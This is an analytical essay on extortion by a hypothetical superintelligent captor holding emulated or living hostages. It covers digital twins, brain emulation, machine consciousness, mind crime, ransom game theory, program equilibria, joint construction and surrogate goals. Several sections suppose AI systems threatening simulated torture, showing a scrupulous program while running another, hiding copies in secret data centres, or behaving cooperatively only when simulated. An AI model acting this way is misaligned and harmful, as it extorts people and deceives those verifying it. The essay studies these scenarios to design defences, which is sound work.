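Suppose the captor stops hiding the program and lets the counterparty watch it run. A figure on the screen calls herself Anna, which is the name of a woman who has been missing for two years. She describes her sister's wedding and begs for help. The counterparty now has to decide whether the program contains a person or only a good imitation of one.

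### Imitating a particular person

Researchers already build imitations of particular people, known as digital twins, by giving a language model information about someone and instructing it to answer as that person would. In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then filled in surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

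In the original 2024 results, the twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, was 85% of the people's own consistency. The researchers have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A twin that knows only basic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
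| A twin that has the interview | 69.4% |
| A twin that has the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A government that has Anna's old survey answers could put the same questions to the captor's program. If a true emulation would match her answers 79.5% of the time and the best twin 72.8%, each match has a likelihood ratio of 1.09 in favor of an emulation, and each mismatch a ratio of 0.75. If the answers are independent, it would take about 250 questions on average to reach a combined ratio of 20, or about 36 against a twin that knew only basic facts about Anna. If a twin matched her answers as often as she does herself, no number of questions would help.

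The twins did less well in other tests. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, each built from a person's answers to over 500 questions. These twins predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared the twins' responses with those of people from the same group in 19 new studies. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins ranked people in exactly the right order. The twins' answers scored 74.8% for closeness to the people's answers, but twins given only basic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. A twin can therefore look accurate mainly because people resemble one another.

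Park and colleagues checked for this fault in their newer twins. The best twins matched the person they were modeled on 73% of the time and a generic twin 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. But in games played for money, they were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Today's twins seem to copy people's opinions better than their behavior.

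A captor also needs to imitate conversation, and the results on this are mixed too. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of a volunteer picked the volunteer's real replies more often than any model's, while five strangers did not. *IMPersona* (2025) reports that models deceived even some family members, but that certain lines of questioning consistently exposed them. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues gave a system ten years of one author's messages and had the author's friends chat with both. The friends identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend pretending to be the author and won seven. Guessing could easily have produced either result, and the rules barred personal questions that would have revealed who was replying.

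A superintelligence could do much better, especially if it had questioned Anna for years. Her turns of phrase on the screen would be evidence that the captor had good information about her, but hardly any evidence that it was emulating her brain. A cryptographic proof that the program had run wouldn't help either, because a captor can run a twin too.

### What makes a program an emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation reproduces the brain's own processes, so it would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

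Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the largest complete map of a nervous system so far, that of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the whole, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

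A map is also only part of what an emulation needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have to measure these in a living brain or guess them, and by late 2025 nobody had recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive. They add that AI could speed up the research, and a superintelligence might do so.

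A recent dispute over a simulated fly shows how easily behavior can mislead. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of its neurons control the fly's direction and speed, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.

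Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington published a project it had begun in December, in which it connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes a neuroscientist who thinks almost any random network might have produced a walking fly if connected the way Eon's was. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

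The counterparty would therefore need evidence from inside the program to link it to a particular brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for known patterns of neural activity, such as the one that tracks which direction a fly is facing. For Anna, the counterparty could compare the program's activity with recordings of her brain made before her capture. If the emulation reproduced recordings that the captor had never seen, including her brain's unusual responses, it would be hard to explain as an imitation. But few people have had more than an ordinary hospital scan, which is far too coarse to identify single neurons.

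The counterparty could also scramble the program's wiring and run it again. If Anna still talked about the wedding, something else in the program must be producing the words, such as a language model hidden beside a simulated brain that plays no part in them. If she fell silent, the wiring would be needed to produce her words, though it might still be the wiring of someone else's brain. The experiment would be cruel if Anna is real, and the counterparty doesn't yet know whether she is.

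Current methods of mapping a brain in this detail require slicing it up after death. If the captor used anything similar, proof that it had emulated Anna would also be strong evidence that her body was dead.

A simulated captive could fail every test of identity and still be conscious. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is none of those volunteers, but in their story she becomes conscious, and the company repeatedly erases her memory and frightens her out of unwanted thoughts. A captor could show the counterparty someone like Emma and falsely claim that she is Anna, while telling the truth that she is conscious and being harmed.

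### Whether computation can be enough

Even a perfect emulation might feel nothing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that it would feel, because they think feeling depends on the structure of the computation rather than the material that carries it out. They mostly leave the argument for this view to others.

David Chalmers gives the best-known argument that pain doesn't require living cells. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She behaves as before, and still complains when she burns her hand. If chips can't support feeling, her pain must fade or stop during the surgery, while she sincerely insists that burns hurt as much as ever. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about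 her own experience.

People who think biology matters can reject the first step. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that besides passing signals, neurons use energy, clear away waste and keep themselves alive, so a chip that matched only their signals would not fully replace them. He thinks feelings are closely tied to the brain's work of keeping a body alive, so a program with nothing to keep alive may lack the basis for them. John Searle argued more simply in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet. Defenders of the computational view reply that a simulated calculation does give a real answer. Neither side has an experiment that would settle whether pain is more like rain or arithmetic.

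Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory does not require living tissue, but it ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. The circuits of an ordinary computer do this very little, so the theory implies that a perfect emulation on such a computer would have next to no experience, while the same emulation on chips wired like a brain might have a great deal. A counterparty that accepted this theory would need to inspect the chips as well as the program. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it separates consciousness from what a mind can do. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all, and an emulation would talk about it for the same reasons people do.

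The philosopher Tom McClelland argues for agnosticism about whether machines could be conscious. Everything scientists know about consciousness comes from humans and other animals, in which computation and living tissue always occur together. Finding that people lose consciousness when a certain process stops doesn't show whether that process would be enough to make a machine conscious, so any confident verdict about a machine goes beyond the evidence. This seems right for now, but it may be less useful to a government that has to act by a deadline, with or without a verdict.

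### Signs of pain that a machine can learn

People usually sidestep these theories and judge by behavior. Hermit crabs, for example, tolerate stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. This suggests that they weigh something like pain against the value of the shell, since a simple reflex would not vary with the shell's quality.

In their 2023 essay *What has feelings?*, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explained why the behavioral tests used to look for feeling in animals are unreliable for language models. Unlike a crab, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes how people in pain talk and what they will give up to make it stop. It has very likely also read the criteria that scientists use. The model can therefore produce the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything, which Andrews and Birch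 call the gaming problem. In 2024, researchers from Google and the London School of Economics, including Birch, told language models that the highest-scoring move in a game would cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain was severe enough, but the researchers did not conclude that the models could feel.

A system trained on human text is about as likely to plead if it doesn't suffer as if it does, so its pleading is little evidence of suffering. This would be less of a problem with a system that had never seen such text. Bostrom and Shulman describe a simple learning program that controls a virtual animal and loses points when sensors register damage to its body. It could learn to protect an injured limb and search for a virtual painkiller with no one to copy. They grant that even this program might lack whatever inside an animal makes pain hurt.

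An emulation made from a scan also avoids the problem in principle, because its cries would come from the same processes as the original person's. But the counterparty would have to know that the captor had not altered it. A captor could make an emulation scream without feeling pain, or cut the connection between pain and speech so that it spoke pleasantly while in agony.

Andrews and Birch would therefore examine what produces the behavior, and they recommend studying a wider range of animals to learn what to look for. One candidate comes from global workspace theory, which Bostrom and Shulman consider closer to the truth than integrated information theory. On this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes at once, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. An inspector could check whether a program has such a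 workspace, then block the signal that represents an injury. If the program stopped complaining about the injury, avoiding its cause and forming memories of it, the signal would have many of the effects that pain has in people. If only the complaints stopped, the program might have been writing a character's lines rather than reporting pain.

A captor that knew what structure the inspectors were looking for could build a program that has it. If the inspectors' theory is true, that program is in pain, so the captor can deceive them only where the theory is wrong. Inspecting a program's structure therefore gives better evidence than a plea for help, but it can't make the counterparty more confident that the program suffers than that the theory is true.

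Researchers still struggle to tell whether a language model is lying by examining its activations, and a brain emulation would be larger and stranger. Bostrom and Shulman suggest accommodating a captor's wish for secrecy by sending in a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found mistreatment, and then discards its memories. But the captor would have to run the inspector on its own machines, and the counterparty would have to trust its report.

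### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. He imagined an AI that simulates vast numbers of people in detail to study human psychology, then destroys them when it has finished. There would be no sign of this outside the computer. He added that an AI might blackmail someone by threatening to mistreat simulated minds, or might create such minds to make people outside wonder whether they too are simulated, as Armstrong's boxed AI does.

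A captor that is bluffing might still create a victim. Suppose it has no emulation of Anna and invents her side of the conversation. Bostrom and Shulman compare such cases to acting. A contented digital actor could play someone in agony without anyone being harmed. But if the actor works by building a detailed model of the character's mind, the model might suffer even though the actor does not. The more detailed the model a captor needs to make Anna convincing, the greater the risk that the model suffers. Demanding questions could therefore lead a bluffing captor to create a real victim.

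It is also unclear how to count victims. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and that running it at double speed packs the same experience into half the time. The earlier warning that inspectors who repeat a second of torture would inflict it again depends on the first claim. If exact repetition adds no experience, a million identical runs contain one victim. This would give the counterparty little protection, since the captor could make each run slightly different with almost no effort.

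### What the doubt does to the ransom

Doubt about whether simulations can feel enters the extended version of Selten's game in the same way as doubt about whether a hostage exists. Let *m* be the counterparty's credence that the program can suffer. The largest demand that it meets in full becomes

*D* = *pmaW* / (1 + *pma*)

where *p* is its credence that the program is running as described, *a* the chance that the captor carries out the threat if offered nothing, and *W* the loss if a being that can suffer comes to harm. Take *W* as 100 and *a* as 0.5, as before, and suppose that the counterparty thinks there is a 10% chance that such a program can suffer. At even odds that the captor is running it, the captor can demand 2.4. Perfect technical proof raises this to 4.8. For a living prisoner, whose ability to suffer nobody doubts, the same proof would raise the demand from 20 to 33.3.

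The captor can do little to prove that an emulation suffers, but it can run more of them. A government may find a claim of ten thousand living prisoners harder to believe than a claim of ten. Doubt about simulated feeling doesn't grow with the number of captives, because if one emulation can suffer, so can ten thousand like it. With ten proven emulations instead of one, *W* rises to 1,000 and the captor can demand 47.6, more than it could for one living prisoner. The captor might also look for a counterparty with fewer doubts, such as an alien civilization of emulations.

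These figures assume that the counterparty multiplies the harm by the chance that it is real. Philosophers of moral uncertainty disagree over whether it should. One alternative is to act on whichever view seems most probable. A government that is 90% sure that programs can't suffer would then concede nothing, but neither would one that is only 51% sure, despite a 49% chance of torture. Multiplying avoids that result, but it leaves the government open to extortion by anyone who can run enough programs, even if it sees only a slight chance that the programs can feel.

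Birch proposes a middle position for both animals and AI. He argues that once there is a realistic possibility that a being can suffer, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, and decide together what is proportionate. He is mainly concerned with farmers, scientists and companies, who can usually reduce the risk by treating the being better. A counterparty doesn't control how the captor treats its captives, and the precaution it is offered is to pay the captor. Payment might spare these captives but encourage the captor to create more, so someone who took simulated suffering seriously could still refuse. The counterparty could take other precautions that don't reward the captor, such as avoiding tests that require it to wake anyone. If the counterparty ever seized the captor's computers, it could treat the files on them as people until it had good reason to think otherwise.

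## Two AIs that show each other their source code

An AI counterparty may be able to read the captor's intentions in the captor's code. Reading an AI without its cooperation is hard even for the people who built it, so this section assumes that each side chooses to show the other its program. Game theorists have studied such exchanges mostly as a way to reach peaceful bargains, but much of their work also applies to ransoms.

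### Swapping a hostage for a ransom

Suppose the two sides have agreed on a ransom and must now make the exchange. The captor can release the captives or keep them, and the counterparty can pay or withhold the money. Neither sees what the other has done until both have acted. The table gives the counterparty's payoff first and the captor's second.

| | Captor releases | Captor keeps |
|---|---|---|
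| Counterparty pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Counterparty withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The counterparty gains by withholding the money whatever the captor does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the captor releases the captives and 1 instead of 0 if the captor keeps them. The captor gains by keeping the captives for the same reason. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although an honest exchange would have given each 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kidnapping gangs and insurers escape it by dealing repeatedly, which a captor that makes a single demand cannot do.

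In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's source code. Each player submits a program, which reads the other program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise cheats. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

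This program is brittle, since one extra space in the other player's code is enough to make it cheat. Two AIs built by different civilizations would never match. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues described a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

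It is less obvious that DupocBot will cooperate with a copy of itself. Each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other will find a proof, and so on forever. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this endless chain isn't needed. It states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of *P*, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The programs can prove this, so by the theorem they can prove *P*, and they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument for a similar program without a limit on proof length. The argument also works with a limit, if the limit is large enough.

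Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one cooperates without running a simulation, after about 100 steps on average. A player who always cheats gets an average of 1.04 against this program, well below the 3 that each player gets when both cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a program that could tell when it was in a simulation might cooperate there and cheat in the real exchange. The SS similarly behaved differently on the day of the inspection.

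Real AIs are harder to read than these programs. No general method can predict how every program will behave from its code, and Lin and colleagues describe the weights of neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents. They have language models write their strategies as ordinary code and read each other's, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had done earlier in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Partial information may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only probabilistic information about what the other program is, and found that the more information the programs had, the more cooperation they could sustain.

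Unlike LockBit, a captor that could show its code would therefore have a way to convince a victim that payment would bring the promised result.

### Proving which program is in charge

All this assumes that the program on display is the one that controls the captor. A captor could show a scrupulous program and run another, and a chip's attestation is only as good as the chip. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has discussed a way round this that he credits to Tim Freeman:

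1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a decision procedure that serves both of their goals.
2. They build a new machine to run it, each watching every stage of the construction.
3. Each hands over everything it owns to the new machine and shuts down.

Dai argued that AIs could achieve the same things by merging as by knowing each other's code. When they merge, neither AI has to find out what program the other was running, because an AI that has given up all its resources can no longer do anything. If the two don't want to merge, each can instead rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches.

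Joint construction needs a site that neither side can secretly control and instruments that both sides trust. Both AIs must be able to check the materials, including the chips, where changing the silicon's impurities can hide a flaw. They also have to transfer their resources so that neither can stop halfway, and each must be sure that the other has held nothing back.

This last requirement concerns the world around the mechanism, while the others concern whether the mechanism works. Even a perfect mechanism is useful only if that world is as the parties suppose. Two failures in cryptocurrency show the difference. In 2016 a thief took about $50 million from an investment fund called the DAO by exploiting a bug in its code, which better checking might have caught. In 2022 the Terra currency system lost about $45 billion of its value within a week because people stopped believing that its coins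 were worth anything. Terra's code did what its designers had written, so better checking of the code would not have prevented the collapse.

The new machine may be exactly what both sides agreed to build, but the captor may still keep another copy of itself and of every emulated captive in a data centre that the counterparty doesn't know about. The AIs can inspect the machine part by part, but to rule out a hidden data centre they would have to account for everything the captor owns. A DupocBot might also cooperate with a cheat if it relied on a faulty proof checker. Tristan Stérin recently used an AI to look for errors in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found seven ways to make it accept a false theorem.

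A captor has several reasons to refuse. It would have to reveal where its computers and captives are before the other side handed over anything. It would also have to exchange its own goals for a compromise, which is a poor deal if it is much stronger. Both sides would need to be close enough to watch the work, which rules out an alien civilization light years away. A human government could watch a captor rebuild itself but has no program to put into a joint successor.

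Joint construction wouldn't remove the hostages' influence either. The captor would use the hostages as leverage in the first step, when the two AIs bargain over how much the new machine should serve each AI.

### Secrets for a reader that cannot use them

A captor that doesn't want to merge may still agree to show its hostages if it can be sure nobody will use what they learn to rescue them. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries close to war, one country was stronger than expected but kept inspectors out because they would also have seen its weak point. Their paper then shows how the countries could have avoided war.

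Each player in the model knows something that the others don't. Before acting, each player chooses a program that can read the other players' programs and then decides what to do and whether to disclose the player's secret. A player can withhold its secret but can't disclose a false one. Suppose every player submits a program that discloses the secret and plays the agreed part if all the others have submitted the agreed program. If someone hasn't, the program tells that player nothing and punishes them.

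DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others hid their private information and tried to leave that player as badly off as possible. These include efficient outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. In the war example, the country shows inspectors its army and its weak point after reading in their program that they will not attack there.

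A captor could do the same with a counterparty whose program ruled out a rescue. In the extended version of Selten's game, with even odds that the hostages exist, a truthful captor stayed silent if giving proof would lower its payoff by more than 13.3. Most of that loss disappears if the counterparty can't exploit what it learns. The captor also loses its best excuse for staying silent, so the counterparty can again treat silence as a sign of bluffing.

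The counterparty also gains, because proof lowers its average payment from 20 to 16.7. Without proof, it pays 20 whether or not there are hostages. With proof, it pays 33.3 half the time and nothing the other half. It gives up the chance of a rescue, but it couldn't have attempted one because it didn't know where to send it.

The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the players can read each other's programs, those programs really govern their behaviour, and the players agree beforehand on the outcome they want. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present-day institution or AI has these abilities, and that AIs from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

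An AI that shows its code may also reveal the information it wanted to keep secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself into a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely. The box releases only what the programs have agreed to disclose, and erases its contents if a copy tries to send anything more. A counterparty's copy could question an emulated captive inside the box and report only that the captive was real. But someone has to build the box, and both sides would have to trust it as much as they would have to trust a joint successor.

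The assumption that nobody can disclose a false secret also overlooks a difference between emulated and living captives. An emulation is data, so a reader with full access to the captor's memory could find it there, but for a living prisoner held elsewhere, that memory contains only the captor's beliefs, which may be wrong. The FARC's records, for example, might have listed Emmanuel as a captive because the FARC mistakenly believed it had him.

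The theorem also leaves open how much the counterparty should pay. If losing the hostages would cost it 100, and each side can punish the other for breaking the agreement, any ransom from 0 to 100 can be an equilibrium.

### Who gains from being readable

Reading a captor's code would mainly help check the fourth part of its claim, that the captives' fate depends on the answer. If the counterparty in the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example sees a 10% chance that the hostages exist and an even chance that the captor would harm them if refused, it should pay up to 5. That limit rises to 10 if the code shows that the captor is certain to harm them if refused and spare them if paid, and falls to zero if the code shows that the captor wouldn't carry out its threat.

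The other AI's code matters just as much. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse, and so make no threat. It is equally plausible that the target foresees that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, and so gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this idealized case, and concludes that it is unclear which side gains from better prediction.

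The essay reports an argument that when one side predicts better than the other, the worse predictor has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver sees it. A superintelligence that could predict a government's every decision would see any commitment the government made, while the government couldn't see the superintelligence's. The government could then commit to refusing any demand, and the superintelligence would know that a threat was useless.

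This is encouraging for humans, but a government would have to commit itself before the captor did, and its commitment would have to be sincere, like that of the boxed AI's listener.

The advantage of committing first may lead two AIs to disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs dividing a resource. Each can lock its successor into demanding 60%, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and then neither can back down. A captor locked into harming its hostages and a counterparty locked into refusing its demands would likewise be unable to back down.

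### Declining to look

Suppose a captor offers to show a counterparty code that commits the captor to hurting the hostages unless the counterparty pays. In an online discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, Wei Dai asked why anyone would accept the offer and do the work of verifying the commitment. The commitment can influence the counterparty only if the counterparty knows about it, and the counterparty would be better off if the captor couldn't make one.

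The value of not reading the code depends on how captors would respond, as does the value of a policy of switching off the boxed AI. If the counterparty never reads the code and never gives in, most captors have no reason to bind themselves, but some will do so anyway and harm their hostages. If reading the code means giving in every time, at a loss of 30, and losing the hostages would be a loss of 100, the counterparty loses less by not reading it as long as fewer than 30% of captors would bind themselves anyway.

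Someone replied to Dai that the captor could already have bound itself to carry out the threat if the counterparty refused to inspect its code. Dai asked how the counterparty would come to believe this rather than the opposite. The obvious way to check is to read the code, which the counterparty refuses to do. If the captor offers other evidence of this second commitment, the counterparty can refuse to look at that too, and the captor then needs a third commitment to punish that refusal.

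The regress stops if the counterparty can't avoid coming to believe that the commitment exists. It might know enough about how such AIs behave to predict the commitment without reading it, or a third party might publish the code. It might also come across the commitment while checking whether the hostages exist, so verifying one part of a claim may reveal another part that it wanted not to know. To prevent this, a program in a sealed box could read everything and pass on only the parts that the counterparty had asked for.

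A commitment can lose its value when observing it has even a small cost. Morgan and Vardy (2013) studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower can pay a small cost to see the move. In many standard cases, the results are the same as if the follower could never see it. In equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it has no reason to pay to look. But if it doesn't look, the leader could change its move without being noticed, so the leader has no reason to make a move that benefits it only when seen. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports a similar result for a follower who sees the move slightly imperfectly.

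If this carries over to hostages, a counterparty that felt sure a captor had bound itself wouldn't make even a small effort to confirm it, so the captor would have no reason to bind itself. But the games Morgan and Vardy studied are mostly models of competing companies, and commitment regained its value when they allowed the players to make mistakes. A government may be easier to threaten than an ideally rational AI simply because it can't resist checking whether the captor has bound itself.

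*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which better information leaves a defender worse off. In the first, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations is real, or decline to guess. A wrong guess carries a large penalty, so the defender declines, and the attacker's best reply gives the defender a payoff of 3. If an AI adviser privately tells the defender the answer, guessing becomes the better choice. The attacker foresees this and switches moves, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2. The defender would have done better with an adviser that had bound itself to keep quiet. A captor that binds itself because it expects someone to read its code is reacting much as the attacker does here.

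The second example shows how a defender's own openness can hurt it. An attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, so it makes only a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Suppose an adviser can publicly prove that the defender is strong, and does so whenever it can. The attacker then takes the adviser's silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

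AIs that can show their code may create this problem for any counterparty that cares about the captives. An AI that would never pay a ransom gains by proving it. If AIs can prove this without any drawback, a captor will conclude that an AI that keeps its code private probably would pay. These examples show that information can do harm, but not how often it does, and a counterparty that never looked would also miss a captor's promise to release the hostages.

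### Refusing threats but accepting offers

A counterparty could also look at all the information and still refuse the captor's demands. Several people who discussed Armstrong's AI favoured a policy of ignoring threats while accepting trades that benefit both sides. A captor that read this policy in the counterparty's code would have no reason to threaten it, just as the boxed AI would have no reason to threaten a listener who is sure to switch it off.

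An agent can keep to this policy only if it doesn't reconsider when a threat arrives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* contrasts two ways of making decisions. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its present choice will cause, so it gives in to any sufficiently credible threat. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. It might disregard even perfect proof that a captor will carry out its threat, because a policy of giving in would have attracted more threats.

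The policy also has to distinguish threats from offers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares each with a default, roughly what the other side would have done if it were simply pursuing its own goals. Carrying out a threat would leave the target worse off than the default, and usually the threatener too.

An AI that is already torturing people might offer to stop for a fee. If it began in order to collect the fee, this is extortion and the policy is to refuse. If it tortures people because it enjoys doing so, it would give up something it values by stopping, and the fee buys a real improvement. The two demands can be worded identically. A human government would have to guess the motive, while an AI with access to the captor's code might be able to determine the motive from the code.

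But a captor that knew about the policy could rewrite itself before showing its code, so that it really did enjoy torture. Its demand would then look like a genuine offer. To catch this, the counterparty would need to know why the captor has its motives, and the captor's current code may not show that. Joint construction wouldn't reveal it either, because it establishes only what the new machine will do.

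A more basic weakness of refusal is that either side can misjudge the other. A captor may commit to its threat believing the counterparty will give in, and find out too late that it won't. Both then follow their policies, and the hostages suffer as a result.

### Making failed threats less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would have gone to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. This avoids the deaths without reducing either country's bargaining power.

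For threats, the best-known version is the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. An agent adopts a new goal that is harmless to lose and cares about it slightly more than about what it really wants to protect. Threateners then target the new goal, so a threatener who carries out a failed threat destroys something that doesn't matter.

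A counterparty worried about emulated captives could adopt a strong dislike of some pointless computation, such as a program that adds up the same numbers forever. The captor would then threaten to run that program rather than to torture anyone. It could also give a zero-knowledge proof that it was running the program, and the counterparty could safely ask for this proof because the program has nobody in it.

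The captor would agree to the switch only if it expected to collect as much as before, so it would want to read the counterparty's code to check that the new dislike was sincere. The counterparty must also be careful, because anyone with a computer can run a pointless program, and the threat therefore no longer raises any doubt about whether the hostages exist. If the counterparty used to concede 4.8 because it had only 10% credence in the hostages, it must keep conceding 4.8, and only to those who could have made the original threat. Otherwise, the switch will make it easier to extort.

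Governments can't adopt a new goal at will, but AI developers may be able to give one to an AI. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) have begun working on this with language model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) instead uses programs that can renegotiate. Two such programs first work out what would happen if each followed its original plan. If the result would be wasteful, and both accept the same improvement on it, they switch to that improvement. In one example, two assistants arranging a meeting would each insist on their own employer's favourite time, so no meeting would happen. After renegotiating, they settle on a third time that is neither employer's favourite.

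DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate as by refusing to, up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In a hostage case where the captor demands 33.3, the hostages are released in every efficient outcome. The counterparty does worst when it pays in full, and the captor does worst when it releases them for nothing. If their original plans would have led the counterparty to refuse and the captor to kill, they could instead agree that the captor will free the hostages and the counterparty will destroy 33.3 of its own wealth. The counterparty then ends up no richer than if it had paid, and the captor no richer than if it had released the hostages for nothing. Neither could have done worse in an efficient outcome, so accepting this deal doesn't weaken either side's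 position.

This result assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, and so already know whether the hostages exist. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A counterparty that wants to discourage threats may have good reason to punish that willingness, because if a captor whose threat fails only has to give up some hostages, threatening becomes less risky and more captors may try it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda acknowledges that AIs may not adopt safe Pareto improvements, for instance because they or their developers have already locked in conflicting commitments.

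In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that don't require the parties to read each other's minds or code. In their example, two countries claim the same newly ice-free sea route, and each is considering sending its navy. They agree to play a substitute game first, in which each privately writes down its move and then both reveal what they wrote. Before playing, they promise that each possible result will determine a particular lottery over what they really do. On average, each lottery leaves neither country worse off than if they had made the written moves at sea, and leaves at least one better off. If the draw is public, everyone can see afterwards whether they kept the promise.

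Human governments could do this, and courts or the fear of a bad reputation could make them keep their word. A captor that had taken over the world would have no court above it, and if its captives were emulations, outsiders might never find out that it had broken its word.
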